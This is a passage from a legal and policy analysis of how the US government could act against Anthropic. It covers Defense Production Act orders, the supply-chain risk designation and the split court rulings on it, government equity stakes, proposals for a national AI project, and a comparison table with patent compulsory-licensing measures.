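### What the Defense Production Act could order

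The most detailed analysis of the threat is by Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting the company. The act's main powers, in Title I, let the president do three things in the name of national defence:

- put a government order ahead of a company's other orders
- require a company to accept and perform a contract
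- allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary

Agencies routinely use the priority power, including for software. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when they used it to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. By default, a regulation lets a company turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Whether a company can refuse therefore depends largely on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

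If the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two contractual limits, the government could have argued that only the terms of sale had changed, because the weights were identical. Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks both arguments are respectable, but that the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts are wary of finding sweeping powers in unclear statutes. In a dispute a decade ago over unlocking iPhones, a judge refused to make Apple write software to defeat its own security, though the government was relying on a weaker law in that case. An order to retrain might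 also violate the company's freedom of speech if choosing what a model will and won't do counts as expression, which is unsettled.

The same test suggests how a demand for model weights would go. Anthropic already supplied models for military systems, so another copy on similar terms would probably count as an existing product. A developer that sells only remote access could argue that it does not supply weights at all. The act is therefore least certain to reach a company that has never let its model leave its own servers, which is the kind of company a government would most need it for.

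According to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, the Pentagon was considering both removing the contract limits and making Anthropic adapt the model. Courthouse News quoted an expert as saying the government had never used the law to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Recent presidents had used the law for pandemic supplies and baby formula. President Biden had applied it to AI, but only to require developers to report on matters such as training and safety tests.

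The Pentagon did not issue an order. If it had, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to step in within days, because a company that defies an order risks criminal penalties.

The act may also have changed since. Congress had last extended it through September 2026. In April a House committee approved a renewal bill by 41 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In October the administration announced fuel projects funded under the act, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. This suggests that the act's funding powers are still in use, but we can infer little from it about whether the power to compel companies has survived.

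### The supply-chain designation

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal findings followed on March 3 and relied on a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government had never publicly designated a company under § 3252, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

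The government soon retreated from Hegseth's announcement. In court it said the § 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing military software, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then agencies including the Treasury and NASA had begun cutting off access, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. The company feared the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

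Officials did not behave as if Anthropic were a saboteur. On March 4, the day after the formal finding, the Pentagon's lead negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using.

### Opposite rulings under two laws

On August 27 Judge Lin, in California, set aside the designation under § 3252. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also held that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else. The government was expected to appeal,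 according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other designation went straight to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 law allows no other court to review it. The court upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. The majority held that this requires no bad intent, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

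Anthropic had stressed that it could not intervene in a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. This is a fair point about dependence on a supplier, but every developer shapes its models through training, so on this reading almost any of them could meet the definition.

Judge Henderson dissented for a related reason. She concluded that the law is about deception because the verbs around "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". A company that openly enforces its contract is not deceiving anyone. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had said "adversary", but that change more clearly widens who can pose a risk than what conduct counts as one.

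The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The Pentagon memorandum behind both designations supports each court in part. In it, the Pentagon objects to the terms of use, but also says the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin's account better explains why officials went further than ending the contract, since ending it would have been enough to deal with an unacceptable term.

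On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same panel or with all the active judges. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and there appears to have been no further ruling by early December.

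### Buying a share of the company

A government can also seek influence as a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using chip funding it had already awarded the company. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest but very little control over Intel's technology.

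Supporters say that taxpayers who finance a company should share its profits. Critics usually object that the government becomes owner, customer and regulator at once, and may favour its own company over competitors. The argument now extends to the Defense Production Act, because the administration has also used it to buy stakes. The House bill would limit such investments. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising the industries they like.

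Senator Sanders's plan for the government to own half of each major AI developer goes much further than the Intel deal. Unlike Intel, the developers would get no money for the shares.

### Proposals for a national AI project

Most proposals for a national project stop short of outright government ownership. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI with human-level general abilities, using long-term contracts with private companies and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of advanced AI within a few years, perhaps by working with AI companies as it does with large defence contractors.

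The argument for this is mainly about security. Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can protect their weights from foreign spies, and thinks decisions about such a powerful technology should go through an official chain of command rather than a start-up's management. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not accept an American project pulling ahead, and might sabotage it.

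The Anthropic dispute adds one argument for government ownership of AI developers and one against it. People who think elected governments should decide how the military uses AI can object that a private company tried to set two of the rules, while those who fear mass surveillance can answer that a state-owned developer would have had no way to refuse. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules on military AI itself. That would address both complaints without government ownership.

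### Legal ground, payment, review and threats

| Measure | Legal ground | What the owner receives | Court review | Did a threat do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1498 | Use for the government, with its consent | Compensation set by a court | A suit for money, while the use continues | Possibly, with ciprofloxacin in 2001 |
| March-in | One of four statutory grounds | Reasonable terms, normally a royalty | Before the licence starts, under the current regulation | Perhaps in a shortage, but not on price |
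| Canada's old licences | An application, unless there was good reason to refuse | Usually 4 percent of the generic's sales | Courts supported the Commissioner | No, the Commissioner granted hundreds |
| German court licence | Failed negotiations and a public interest | A royalty set by the court | A court makes the decision | No, a competitor applied |
| Defense Production Act order | National defence | Normally the price of the order | The company can sue, but risks penalties if it refuses to comply | Not with Anthropic |
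| Supply-chain designation | A written finding of a security risk | Nothing | Can come after the designation takes effect | Not with Anthropic |
| Equity stake | An agreement, or a new law | A purchase price, or nothing under the Sanders plan | Mainly if an owner challenges the law or the deal | Unclear with Intel |

The Defense Production Act is the closest of the newer measures to Section 1498. Both let the government meet its own needs over a company's objection, and both normally involve payment. But Section 1498 only stops a patent owner from blocking the government's use of an invention. A production order can make the company do the work, which gives the government a large advantage when an AI model is closed.

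Court review protects a patent owner facing march-in better than it protects a designated company, because the licence cannot take effect until the appeals are over. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend its designation during the case, but in April the court refused, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The designation had been in force for more than six months when the court ruled on it. However, a court can cancel a designation, as Lin did, while no court can stop government use under Section 1498.

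The threats also worked differently. Bayer lowered the price of ciprofloxacin after officials threatened its patent, and it kept a very large customer. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon limits that the company considered part of its purpose, so Anthropic could not settle by offering a discount. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, so Anthropic's punishment can't explain those agreements.

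The government's treatment of Anthropic may well affect later contractors. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, says the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. CCIA has an interest in the matter, but the worry is reasonable when a supplier can't know in advance which contract term an official will call essential. The Commerce Department's letter to Harvard created similar uncertainty, because officials in that case also announced action before making the findings that the law requires.

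A designation affects a company's business differently from government use of its patents. When the military bought Italian tetracycline, Pfizer kept its other customers and could claim compensation. A designation takes no property, so the company probably can't claim compensation as it could if the government seized its trade secrets. The company loses its military sales, and the designation can also frighten away customers with no connection to the military.

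A designation is also a poor way to obtain technology. An agency that relies on Section 1498 gets the product, but the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, nine days after Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting.
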